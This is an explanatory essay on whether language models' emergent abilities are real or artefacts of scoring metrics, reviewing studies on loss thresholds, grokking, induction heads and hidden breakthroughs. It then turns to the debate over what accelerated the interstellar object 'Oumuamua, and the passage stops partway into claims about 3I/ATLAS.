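Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to get useful measurements from models that still fail at a task. They gave a model a worked solution and recorded how well it predicted each token, for example whether the correct token was among its top five guesses. A model that cannot solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps in a solution it is given. They used these measurements from early in a training run to forecast accuracy across an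 18-fold increase in computation, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

When Patel and colleagues used loss on ordinary web text to rank 18 models on hard reasoning tests, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect. A ranking based on a combination of their own measurements had a correlation of 0.81.

So Wei's doubt no longer holds in general, but it still applies to many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them. The others included tasks with noisy scores, no trend, falling scores or sudden breakthroughs. Small changes in the experiment, such as the number of answer options, sometimes coincided with a completely different pattern on the same benchmark.

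Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later found one reason for this with Schoelkopf and colleagues. Their 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traces the calculation of a multiple-choice score from beginning to end. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write. This probability rises fairly reliably with scale. On one science benchmark, about 90 percent of questions showed a correlation above 0.75 between the logarithm of this probability and training computation.

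The next stage of the calculation compares the right answer's probability with those of the wrong options, and only 40 percent of questions still had such a strong correlation after this stage. The wrong options' probabilities change too. If the right answer's probability doubles from 1 to 2 percent while a wrong one's triples from 1 to 3 percent, the model has become better at predicting the right answer but chooses the wrong one. This matches what Wei and colleagues saw in LaMDA, where the right and wrong options gained probability together until the right one became more likely than the others.

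The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, did not restore the lost correlation. It also compares the right answer with the wrong options, so it fluctuates when they do. A metric can therefore turn a jump into a smooth curve without making the next model's score any easier to predict.

Wei also pointed out that on one of the six BIG-Bench tasks, which asks for words in a phonetic alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply at the model size where the score begins to rise sharply. The derivation of *p*^*L* assumes that the loss on the task falls smoothly, so a change of metric cannot explain away this jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, accepts that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss and inside models during training.

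### Sudden, unpredictable and important

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. People who call an ability emergent may mean that it appeared suddenly, that nobody could have predicted it, or that it matters. Wei's short definition requires only that larger models have the ability and smaller ones do not. Schaeffer and colleagues criticized a narrower idea of emergence, which requires the change to be both sharp and unpredictable. An ability can therefore be emergent under Wei's definition without meeting these stricter requirements.

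Whether a change is *sudden* depends on the metric and on how far apart the models are in size. Some critics of the 2022 paper said that adding one weight to a million-weight model could hardly take it from guessing to 90 percent, so any curve would be smooth if researchers trained enough sizes in between. Wei granted that this was reasonable in theory, but developers do not train all those sizes. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, so even if a score would climb smoothly between 62 and 540 billion, developers see a single jump. Other critics blamed the graph's logarithmic axis for model scale, but when Wei redrew the graph of arithmetic scores with an ordinary axis, the leap between GPT-3's 7- and 13-billion-weight models remained.

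A sudden change may still be predictable. Exact match on three-digit addition rose sharply, yet a formula with two constants gave a value close to the final score. A gradual change can also be hard to predict, as happened with the Brier score. Predicting a score requires knowing what to measure beforehand and which formula applies, and neither is obvious for a new task. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

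Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As the height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can forecast success by measuring height. But for many complicated real-world tasks, nobody knows what to measure in place of height, because nobody can break the task into simpler steps before a model has solved it.

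Public accounts of the Stanford work went well beyond its evidence on this point. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a university news article, told readers they need not worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quoted Schaeffer as saying "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper had shown that some jumps look smooth in hindsight under a metric chosen for the purpose. To see an ability coming, researchers would have to choose the metric in advance and show that it forecasts the score they care about.

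An ability's importance doesn't depend on whether it appeared suddenly or unpredictably. Many useful and harmful tasks require a long series of correct steps, and for these the whole-answer score is the realistic one. In a 20-step task, improving accuracy at each step from 90 to 95 percent raises the chance of finishing from 12 to 36 percent. A user would notice that difference even if the model had improved smoothly.

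But an exact-match score from a single attempt can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts will probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks. Someone who can easily check the results, as a hacker can by seeing whether an attack works, could run the model 1,000 times and have a 63 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The ability would then matter well before the graph of single-attempt scores begins to rise.

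## Jumps that remain when the scoring is smooth

Some jumps remain even with a smoother metric. On the phonetic-alphabet task that Wei singled out, the loss curve itself bent sharply. Researchers have since found other abrupt changes that remain when answers receive partial credit, some by comparing many models and others by following one model through training. The strength of this evidence varies widely.

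### A threshold in the training loss

A model's size is a poor guide to how much it has learned. Meta's 13-billion-weight LLaMA beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, college and professional knowledge, because it had trained on more and better-filtered text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares test scores with the loss each model had reached in training.

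Researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematical word problems in both languages. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion weights and at most 500 billion tokens of training, stayed close to guessing on all four.

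A threshold in loss would look like a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss of a model with *N* weights roughly follows

loss(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α

where *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and *N*₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability needs the loss to fall below a value η, a model must have at least

*N* = *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α)

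weights. Smaller models score at chance even though their loss has been falling smoothly. The required size can also rise quickly. If α were 0.3, an ability whose threshold was half as far above *L*∞ would need a model ten times as large.

Multiple-choice accuracy is all-or-nothing, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability assigned to the right option also began to improve only once the loss had fallen far enough. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress. On a four-option question, their version of the score averages 1.5 for a model that always puts all its probability on option A, and 0.75 for one that gives every option 25 percent. Neither model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by spreading its probability evenly across the options, and only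 a score below 0.75 shows that it has learned something about the questions.

This point also makes some of the smooth curves in the debate over metrics weaker evidence. On a two-option question, giving each option a 50% chance earns a Brier score of 0.25. The four imaginary models in the previous section scored 0.36, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24, so only the last did better than guessing. Du and colleagues believe that only the largest model beat guessing when Schaeffer's team smoothed the BIG-Bench jumps, too, but they had to assume how the team had scaled the scores.

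Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once they began to rise, rather than jumping. They also checked continuous metrics on only two of the four benchmarks. GSM8K requires a chain of correct steps but gives credit only for the final answer, so compounding errors might explain its flat start. The loss figure of 2.2 can't be applied to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

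*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) gives the broader finding some support. It describes models of several sizes that learned to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models needed fewer training examples to gain an ability, but the ability generally appeared at about the same loss in models of every size. One ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at just over 0.1, so different abilities don't always share a threshold, as Du's four benchmarks did.

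### Grokking

Comparisons between models of different sizes always leave gaps, so they can miss a smooth rise between two sizes. Researchers who track one model through training can measure it at much shorter intervals. The best-known abrupt change they have found this way is *grokking*, in which a network learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A network trains on some of the possible sums, and researchers test it on the rest. It soon gets every training sum right but does no better than chance on the others. After much more training, it quickly becomes accurate on those too. The loss on the test sums also drops sharply, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain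 the jump.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts how Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. It treated numbers as angles and added them with trigonometric identities, such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Angles start again after a full turn, as the hours do, so this method works for any pair of numbers. Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it each earlier copy of the network contained. A quantity like this, which is calculated from a model's internals and changes continuously as a mechanism forms, is called a *progress measure*. The mechanism for adding angles had grown gradually while the test score was flat. The score jumped when the mechanism was complete and began to dominate, and the network then shed the parts that held memorised answers.

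A simpler problem, known as parity, shows why progress may not show in a network's answers. The network receives a string of random zeros and ones and must learn whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd or even. A network that has found two of the positions will still be right only half the time, because the third digit is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. No metric could give useful partial credit, since the network's answers contain no information about the correct answers. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on parity problems in 2022, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply. Measurements of the weights showed that the networks had been getting closer to identifying the secret positions throughout.

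Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, or groups of connected parts, one of which memorises and the other generalises. Developers often use *weight decay*, which penalises large weights. The generalising circuit needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers, so it eventually replaces the memorising one. From this explanation, they predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed. A network that had generalised could go back to memorising if it was trained further on too few examples, and some networks would generalise late and only in part.

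It is much less clear how far this applies to large language models. A grokking experiment repeats a small set of examples many times, whereas 93.4 percent of the documents in Du and colleagues' training text appeared only once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that researchers have not shown that the numerical results carry over. Berti and colleagues describe one attempt to extend the explanation based on competition between memorising and generalising to models of different sizes and amounts of training data. It suggests that something similar may lie behind emergent abilities. Du and colleagues add that a language model could master one pattern, such as addition, while still far from learning the rest of its text.

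### Induction heads

The clearest case in language models involves *induction heads*. An induction head is a type of *attention head*, a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. If a text runs A B C A B, the head predicts C.

Olsson and colleagues found that these heads formed within a narrow stretch of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They measured how much the model gains from extra context by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. That gain increased sharply in the same stretch, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

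Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues tested for causation by altering the model's design. An induction head normally relies on another head in an earlier layer, but the new design let a single layer do both jobs. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and in deeper models the change came earlier. This is much better evidence than a jump in a graph, because changing the supposed cause also changed the effect.

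Even when a model's behaviour changes sharply, the parts inside it may change smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later controlled experiment in which many attention heads gradually came to behave like induction heads, and their combined effect caused the sharp change in the model's behaviour.

### Breakthroughs hidden in an average

If abrupt changes are common in training, one likely reason most loss curves still look smooth is that the loss is an average. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, each suddenly but at a different time, and each relevant to 1 percent of the text. Its average loss falls in 100 small steps, which look like a slope on a graph.

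*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a real jump in BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT normally develops attention heads that follow grammatical relations, and its loss drops sharply as they form. When researchers suppressed this structure, the loss on new text declined smoothly, but the model's use of context still improved in a series of jumps, beginning with the longest stretches of text. In ordinary BERT these jumps seemed to come all at once, but perhaps only because the researchers had saved fewer copies of the model at that stage of training.

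To find such jumps, researchers usually have to decide beforehand which skill to measure. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method that does not require this. They trained a model with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers, and every 20 steps they recorded its loss on each digit of the answers. They then divided each change in loss among the different directions in which the weights had moved. In its simplest form, the calculation for one digit is

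change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction)

The full method adds a correction for curvature. They next grouped together digits whose losses had changed in a similar way along the same direction, and checked whether any group matched a recognisable skill. Carrying a one was the hardest skill to find:

| What the researchers grouped by | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups whose sharpest bend came after the average loss levelled off |
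|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss divided among single weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss divided among directions | 97% | 36% |

The method found a skill that was not visible in the ordinary loss curves. In a second model, which had 40 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia, it identified grammatical patterns such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

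The last column of the table is weaker evidence of sudden learning than it seems. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, but even a gentle curve has such a moment. Some of their graphs do show sudden changes along one direction, but the total loss on the same tokens stayed smooth, so a user of the model would not have noticed them. For each direction, they also left out the tokens whose loss rose along it, which were about half of the tokens on average. The method needs many saved copies of a model, and they have tried it only on small models.

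### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average can also stay flat because its parts move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 publicly available models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, which they divided into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each model by the correct option's share of the total probability the model gave to all the options.

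The average score hardly changed among models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² operations. Within that range, however, scores on easy questions first rose and then fell, while scores on hard ones did roughly the reverse. Above it, both improved, and the average climbed steeply. Wu and Lo reported similar patterns, some of them faint, on five other tasks. Two questions show the effect in Pythia, a family of models that all trained on the same text:

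| Size of Pythia model (weights) | Probability of "chocolate" as the product of cacao seeds (easy group) | Probability of "7" as the most questions out of 35 one can miss and still score 80% (hard group) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 37% | 17% |
| 160 million | 71% | 4% |
| 1 billion | 32% | 8% |

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions often contain a trap, and that a model has to improve a little before it can fall into it. One question asks where heat does *not* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models assigned the right answer an average probability of only 18 percent, and assigned 29 percent to an option that would have been right without the "not". But another wrong option also got 29 percent, and overlooking the "not" doesn't explain that. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to *double descent*, a known pattern in which a network's errors on new data fall,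 rise and fall again as the network grows.

The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may have produced some of the pattern. They judged difficulty by how well the models below the threshold had done on the same questions. If those models were partly guessing, the "easy" group would include questions they had answered correctly by luck, and larger models would not have the same luck. One of the "easiest" questions asks roughly what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy. But Wu and Lo sorted three benchmarks without a jump in the same way and did not see the pattern. That makes luck a less likely explanation, though models that improve steadily from the start are probably guessing less. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would be a fairer test.

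Their results also only partly support the idea that jumps survive a smooth metric. On a set of Persian questions, the jump disappeared under their continuous score. When they used the right option's raw probability instead of its share, the jump in arithmetic also disappeared, and only MMLU's remained. But the raw probability was less closely related to accuracy, so it is not obviously the better choice.

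Wu and Lo then tried to forecast the jumps. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, extended both, and converted their average into a predicted accuracy. On MMLU this predicted the steep rise, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they had picked the threshold by eye, from a graph that included the larger models, and had chosen types of curve to suit the pattern they had already seen. More flexible curves gave poor forecasts. A real forecast would require settling these choices before anyone trained the larger models.

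### A transition in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for an abrupt change in a model with only 3.6 million weights as it learned to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They trained it five times. At intervals during training, they had each version write 30,000 characters and counted the real and invented words.

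At around steps 230 to 250, the average length of the real words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and these words became more evenly spread through the text. The variety of invented words peaked and then collapsed, and fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". None of these changes was visible in the loss. Hong and Hong argued that so many measures would not change together if the transition were an artefact of the metric.

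That argument is weaker than it looks, because every measure came from the same generated text and the same list of valid words. OPERA's neutrino measurements also agreed with one another, but their times all came from one clock. The way the text was generated could also create a jump, because the program by default always chose the most probable next character. If the probability of "u" after "yo" rises from 49 to 51 percent while the only rival falls from 51 to 49, the program goes from never writing "you" to always writing it. A word also counted as real only if every letter was right, as in exact-match scoring. Hong and Hong could test whether these choices caused the jump by measuring the probability that the model gives to whole words, which needs no generated text.

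### Why a predictable loss does not give a predictable score

Developers can forecast a model's overall loss quite well before they train it, but test scores are harder to forecast. Du and colleagues point out that a score depends on the loss on particular answers, while the forecast loss is an average over all the training text. If answers of a certain kind make up one token in a million, the loss on them could fall from 3 to 0, which means complete mastery, and the average would change by only 0.000003.

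In multiple choice, the probabilities of the wrong options change too, so small forecasting errors can reverse the result. Suppose a forecast gives 2.0 percent to the right answer and 1.8 percent to the strongest wrong one. If the actual probabilities are 1.8 and 2.0 percent, the model will choose the wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that forecasters must predict the probabilities of both the right and wrong options, and they thought it might be possible to find scaling laws for the wrong ones.

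The two sides of the emergence debate interpret the same behaviour differently. Earlier researchers had found that the probabilities of right and wrong options rose together for most of training and separated only near the end. Schaeffer's team says such changes in the probabilities of wrong options explain why scores are hard to predict. Du and colleagues see the late separation as evidence of emergence, because a multiple-choice test is meant to measure whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and until then the model could not.

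Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task, an approach that does not involve the wrong options. This training made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By tracking how this shift depended on the amount of extra training data, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

### Whether a jump is emergence at all

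Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object in *Large Language Models and Emergence* to how both sides use the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. An engineer, for example, can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. An emergent property doesn't have to appear suddenly, and a sudden improvement isn't enough to show emergence, since a computer program may fail until someone writes its last piece and then work perfectly.

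They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly to such an organisation, as in a phase transition.
- The system uses compressed internal representations.
- It discovers new internal building blocks for describing regularities.
- It can use what it learned on one task to do others.

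Researchers would have to look inside a language model to establish most of these, because test scores alone cannot show that it has reorganised internally. Krakauer and colleagues do not accept double descent as a sign of emergence, because it can also occur in simple statistical regression. They are more interested in a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to build an internal picture of the board. But they consider even that case unproven, since another study described the supposed picture as a large collection of rules of thumb.

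For a developer worried about a dangerous ability, when it will appear matters more than whether it should be called emergent. Requiring researchers to look inside a model is still useful, because it could distinguish a model that has begun to work in a new way from one whose score has merely crossed a threshold. The network that learned to add angles seems to meet several of the five conditions. It uses a compact method, built from trigonometric functions, that works on sums that were not in its training data. Du and colleagues did not look for a comparable change inside their models at a loss of 2.2.

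*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, bases its verdict on metrics partly on the studies by Du, by Wu and Lo, and by Kangaslahti and their colleagues. Tung-Yu Wu and Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the review, also co-wrote two of those studies. The review leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. It also warns that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective. Researchers have usually studied a finished mechanism and then searched earlier copies of the model for its beginnings, which they cannot do for an ability that has not yet appeared.

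## One object, briefly seen: 'Oumuamua

Astronomers had only one chance to observe 'Oumuamua, which was already leaving the solar system when they found it. By contrast, researchers who miss the start of an abrupt change in a small network can retrain the network and watch more closely.

### Eleven weeks of observations

The Pan-STARRS1 telescope in Hawaii discovered 'Oumuamua on 19 October 2017, forty days after its closest approach to the Sun. It had entered the solar system at about 26 km per second, too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it. By 2 January 2018 it was so faint that even the Hubble Space Telescope could barely detect it.

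'Oumuamua's brightness varied about 25-fold as it tumbled. *Discovery and Preliminary Characterization of a Third Interstellar Object* (2025) links this to a pancake shape, about six times as wide as it was thick. No telescope could see the shape directly, and the estimated size depends on how reflective the surface was. If it reflected a tenth of the sunlight, it was about 115 metres across and 19 metres thick.

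Nobody saw a coma, the cloud of gas and dust around an active comet. In *Non-Gravitational Acceleration in the Trajectory of 1I/2017 U1 (ʻOumuamua)*, Micheli, Farnocchia and colleagues (2018) estimated that at most about a kilogram of fine dust lay within 750 km of the object.

They also compared 209 measurements of its position with the path that gravity alone would produce. Ten were off by more than five sigma. The misfit disappeared when they added a slight push away from the Sun, of (5.01 ± 0.16) × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared at Earth's distance. That is about a thousandth of the Sun's gravity there, but 30 sigma from zero.

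A systematic error could also produce a 30-sigma result, so the team repeated the calculation with parts of the data. The push appeared at 7.3 sigma in the ground-based observations alone, and at 12 sigma or more in the Hubble data combined with just one set of ground observations. A fault in a single telescope therefore cannot explain it.

Katz, in *Evidence against non-gravitational acceleration of 1I/2017 U1 'Oumuamua*, remained sceptical because the scatter among positions measured at nearly the same time shrank suspiciously when the team added the push. *On The Spin Dynamics of Elongated Minor Bodies* (2021) answered this objection and found the push at 26 sigma in a separate calculation. Spada (2023), in *Revisiting the trajectory of the interstellar object 'Oumuamua*, also confirmed the push. Both later studies used the same observations, so they mainly check the calculation.

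Comets often drift off course in this way, because gas escaping from their sunlit side pushes them like a weak rocket. Micheli and colleagues thought this was the most plausible cause, but their model predicted 0.4 kg of dust a second, which telescopes should have seen unless the grains were unusually large. 'Oumuamua would also have needed about 15 times less cyanogen, a gas common in comets, than its water output implied. Roman Rafikov objected that escaping gas should also have quickly changed the object's spin. *On the Anomalous Acceleration of 1I/2017 U1 'Oumuamua* (2019) acknowledged all these difficulties but still considered venting gas the simplest explanation.

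### The light-sail proposal

Bialy and Loeb (2018), in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, proposed that sunlight was pushing the object. Light exerts a slight pressure on anything it hits, and the resulting acceleration is

*a* = *C* × *P* × *A*/*m*

where *P* is the pressure of sunlight, *A* the area facing the Sun, *m* the mass, and *C* a number between 1 for a black surface and 2 for a perfect mirror. At Earth's distance *P* is about 4.6 millionths of a newton per square metre. To accelerate as observed, 'Oumuamua could have had only a kilogram or two of mass for each square metre facing the Sun. At the density of ordinary materials, that is a sheet less than a millimetre thick.

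Micheli and colleagues had rejected sunlight as the cause because a solid body would need a density thousands of times lower than an asteroid's. Bialy and Loeb avoided this problem by proposing a thin, shiny sheet instead. The push from sunlight points directly away from the Sun and weakens with distance in a way that fits the data. It produces no coma and avoids Rafikov's problem with the spin. A sheet would also fit the flattened shape and the weak heat emission. Bialy and Loeb calculated that it could survive a journey of tens of thousands of light years.

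But they had to assume a kind of object that nobody had seen. They allowed that some unknown natural process might make such sheets. Otherwise, 'Oumuamua could be artificial, either a discarded light sail (a thin sheet that uses sunlight to propel a spacecraft) or a working probe sent towards Earth.

If 'Oumuamua was a discarded sail, finding one so soon suggests that such sails are common. An estimate that Bialy and Loeb cite implies that about one such object is closer to the Sun than Earth is at any given time. According to a letter in Inference's *The Color Out of Space*, the galaxy would then contain more than 6 × 10²³ of them, which is hard to believe of discarded equipment. Bialy and Loeb pointed out that the estimate was also 100 to 100 million times higher than theories of natural objects had predicted, and that the discrepancy would disappear if 'Oumuamua were a probe aimed at us.

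The probe hypothesis has other problems. The European Southern Observatory (ESO, 2018) noted that the object was tumbling and that its smooth acceleration was unlike that of thrusters. Astronomers also searched for artificial radio signals and found none (PlanetPlanet, 2023). Discarded equipment could well tumble and emit no signals, but that explanation again faces the problem with numbers.

*Observable tests for the light-sail scenario of interstellar objects* (2022) adds two objections that apply to both versions. Sunlight would push a tumbling sail sideways as well as outwards, but Micheli and colleagues found no significant sideways push. A flat sheet would nearly vanish when edge-on, so its brightness should have varied far more than 25-fold. The brightness argument is weaker because Bialy and Loeb had allowed for curved sheets, which might not vanish.

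### Hydrogen ice and nitrogen ice

If gas pushed 'Oumuamua, it must have been a gas that telescopes would have missed. Water vapour could have supplied at most half the push, because sunlight could not evaporate enough water ice. Astronomers therefore looked at ices that evaporate more easily.

In *Evidence that 1I/2017 U1 ('Oumuamua) was composed of molecular hydrogen ice* (2020), Seligman and Laughlin suggested that the object was made of frozen hydrogen. Frozen hydrogen evaporates with very little heat, which is both the idea's appeal and the main objection to it. In *Destruction of molecular hydrogen ice and Implications for 1I/2017 U1 ('Oumuamua)* (2020), Hoang and Loeb calculated that starlight would have destroyed a hydrogen iceberg on its way to the solar system.

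Nitrogen ice lasts much longer, and it covers parts of Pluto. Jackson and Desch (2021), in *1I/'Oumuamua as an N2 ice fragment of an exo-Pluto surface*, proposed that 'Oumuamua had broken off a Pluto-like body around another star. Nitrogen ice is very reflective, so the object would have been only about 45 metres across and 7.5 metres thick. Their proposal fits the acceleration and the lack of a visible coma.

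The difficulty is finding enough nitrogen. The estimate Bialy and Loeb cite implies that each star ejects roughly 10¹⁵ such objects. Although each object is small, their nitrogen ice would total more than half of Pluto's mass, and Pluto itself is mostly rock and water ice. Jackson and Desch answer that young star systems could contain many Pluto-like bodies, and that disturbances like one in our solar system's past could break up their surfaces and eject large numbers of fragments.

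### Hydrogen trapped in water ice

Bergner and Seligman (2023), in *Acceleration of 1I/'Oumuamua from radiolytically produced H2 in H2O ice*, tried to keep hydrogen's advantages without needing a hydrogen iceberg. They proposed the following sequence:

1. 'Oumuamua began as a small, icy body, rich in water, which another star system threw out.
2. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, penetrated metres into the ice and broke up water molecules. Some of the freed hydrogen atoms joined in pairs to form hydrogen gas.
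3. At around 10 degrees above absolute zero, the surrounding ice trapped the gas.
4. Near the Sun, heat spread inwards. Between 15 and 140 degrees above absolute zero, the disordered ice rearranged itself and its pores collapsed, which released the hydrogen while the water stayed frozen.
5. The hydrogen escaped from the sunlit side and pushed the object away from the Sun.

The instruments that observed 'Oumuamua could not have detected hydrogen. Because hydrogen is so light, it might also leave most of the dust in the ice. Larger comets should produce hydrogen too, but only in their outer few metres, so the gas has far more mass to push and hardly affects their paths.

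Bergner and Seligman assumed that cosmic rays had turned 23 to 28 percent of the water into hydrogen. They calculated that if 'Oumuamua was moderately reflective, its outer two to four metres would hold enough hydrogen to explain its acceleration. In their model, the Sun warmed the ice enough to release hydrogen to a depth of 2.5 metres if the ice conducted heat poorly, and 8 metres if it conducted heat well.

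*Accelerating 'Oumuamua with H2 is challenging* (Ligterink, 2023) argued that this share was much too high. The table gives Ligterink's upper limits for the outer ten metres. The first column of results uses the fastest rate of hydrogen production measured in any experiment, and the second uses a more typical rate.

| Time in interstellar space | Water converted, fastest rate | Water converted, typical rate |
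|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| 500 million years | 24.6% | 12.8% |
| 1 billion years | 40.9% | 23.2% |

'Oumuamua's motion suggests an age of about 100 million years. Ligterink added that most experiments reached only about 5 percent and then seemed to level off. One reached 35 percent, but it used ultraviolet light, which does not penetrate deep into ice, and a mixture unusually rich in methanol.

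Bergner and Seligman replied that the age was only a rough statistical estimate and that the experiments had not clearly levelled off. They also pointed out that some versions of their model had up to 4.5 times as much hydrogen as they needed, so those versions could work with a conversion of around 6 percent, close to Ligterink's limit for an object 100 million years old. But they require the fastest production rate and three times as much ice as dust. Ligterink considered that much ice unlikely, since the best-studied comet has more dust than ice. Bergner and Seligman replied that comets vary widely. The model therefore remains viable, but it needs favourable values for several quantities at once if 'Oumuamua really was that young.

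Hoang and Loeb (2023), in *Implications of evaporative cooling by H2 for 1I/'Oumuamua*, pointed out that Bergner and Seligman had left out the heat that escaping hydrogen carries away. Including it shrank the volume of ice warm enough to rearrange itself by a factor of five to nine, leaving too little hydrogen to explain the object's acceleration. However, Hoang and Loeb's calculation keeps the share of hydrogen at the surface constant, so it may overstate the cooling if the surface runs out. Bergner and Seligman's reply to Ligterink does not discuss this point.

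These proposals show that an ordinary explanation is possible, but nobody can now confirm any of them for 'Oumuamua, because the measurements that could distinguish between them, such as a detection of hydrogen or nitrogen gas, had to be made while it was nearby. An objection to one kind of ice does little to support a light sail while other kinds remain possible.

Researchers still describe the status of 'Oumuamua differently. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) reports a consensus that current knowledge does not justify claims of alien technology. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) calls the object "unresolved and contested" and discusses it as a candidate for further testing, but stresses that this label is not an estimate of the probability that it was artificial. The two papers can both be right, because astronomers can reject a claim of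 alien technology without knowing which natural process explains the object.

### Dark comets and 2I/Borisov

'Oumuamua's combination of features looked less strange once astronomers found *dark comets*, objects on orbits near Earth's that also have no visible coma but accelerate in a way that gravity does not explain. *Two Distinct Populations of Dark Comets Delineated by Orbits and Sizes* (2024) counts fourteen. The first, 2003 RM, has a radius of about 150 metres, and its acceleration is 60 sigma from zero. The sizes and directions of the accelerations do not match what sunlight would produce, so escaping gas is the likely cause.

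Dark comets make a natural explanation for 'Oumuamua more plausible, but the match is imperfect because 'Oumuamua's acceleration was orders of magnitude larger than theirs. Nobody has detected gas from dark comets either, so astronomers infer it by ruling out other causes, much as Micheli's team did for 'Oumuamua. But dark comets orbit the Sun, so astronomers have more chances to look for the gas.

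The second known interstellar object, 2I/Borisov, arrived in 2019 and was clearly a comet. It also accelerated, but *The Interstellar Interlopers* (2022) finds nothing mysterious about this because the comet was visibly losing material. Borisov's ratio of carbon monoxide to water was about 1 to 1, compared with about 1 to 20 for a typical comet in our solar system. This shows that comets from other stars can have unusual compositions, and any explanation of 'Oumuamua that relies on ice seems to require an unusual composition too.

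### 3I/ATLAS and a new claim of alien technology

The ATLAS survey telescope in Chile found the third known interstellar object on 1 July 2025, almost four months before its closest approach to the Sun. Within weeks, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb suggested in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (2025) that it might be an alien craft, possibly a hostile one. They called their paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and did not necessarily believe the hypothesis.

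Their evidence included its path, which lay within about 5 degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit. They gave this a probability of 0.2 percent. The path would also take it fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. They estimated the chances that each planet would be so well placed at 5.5, 4.0 and 2.2 percent, and multiplied them to get about 0.005 percent.

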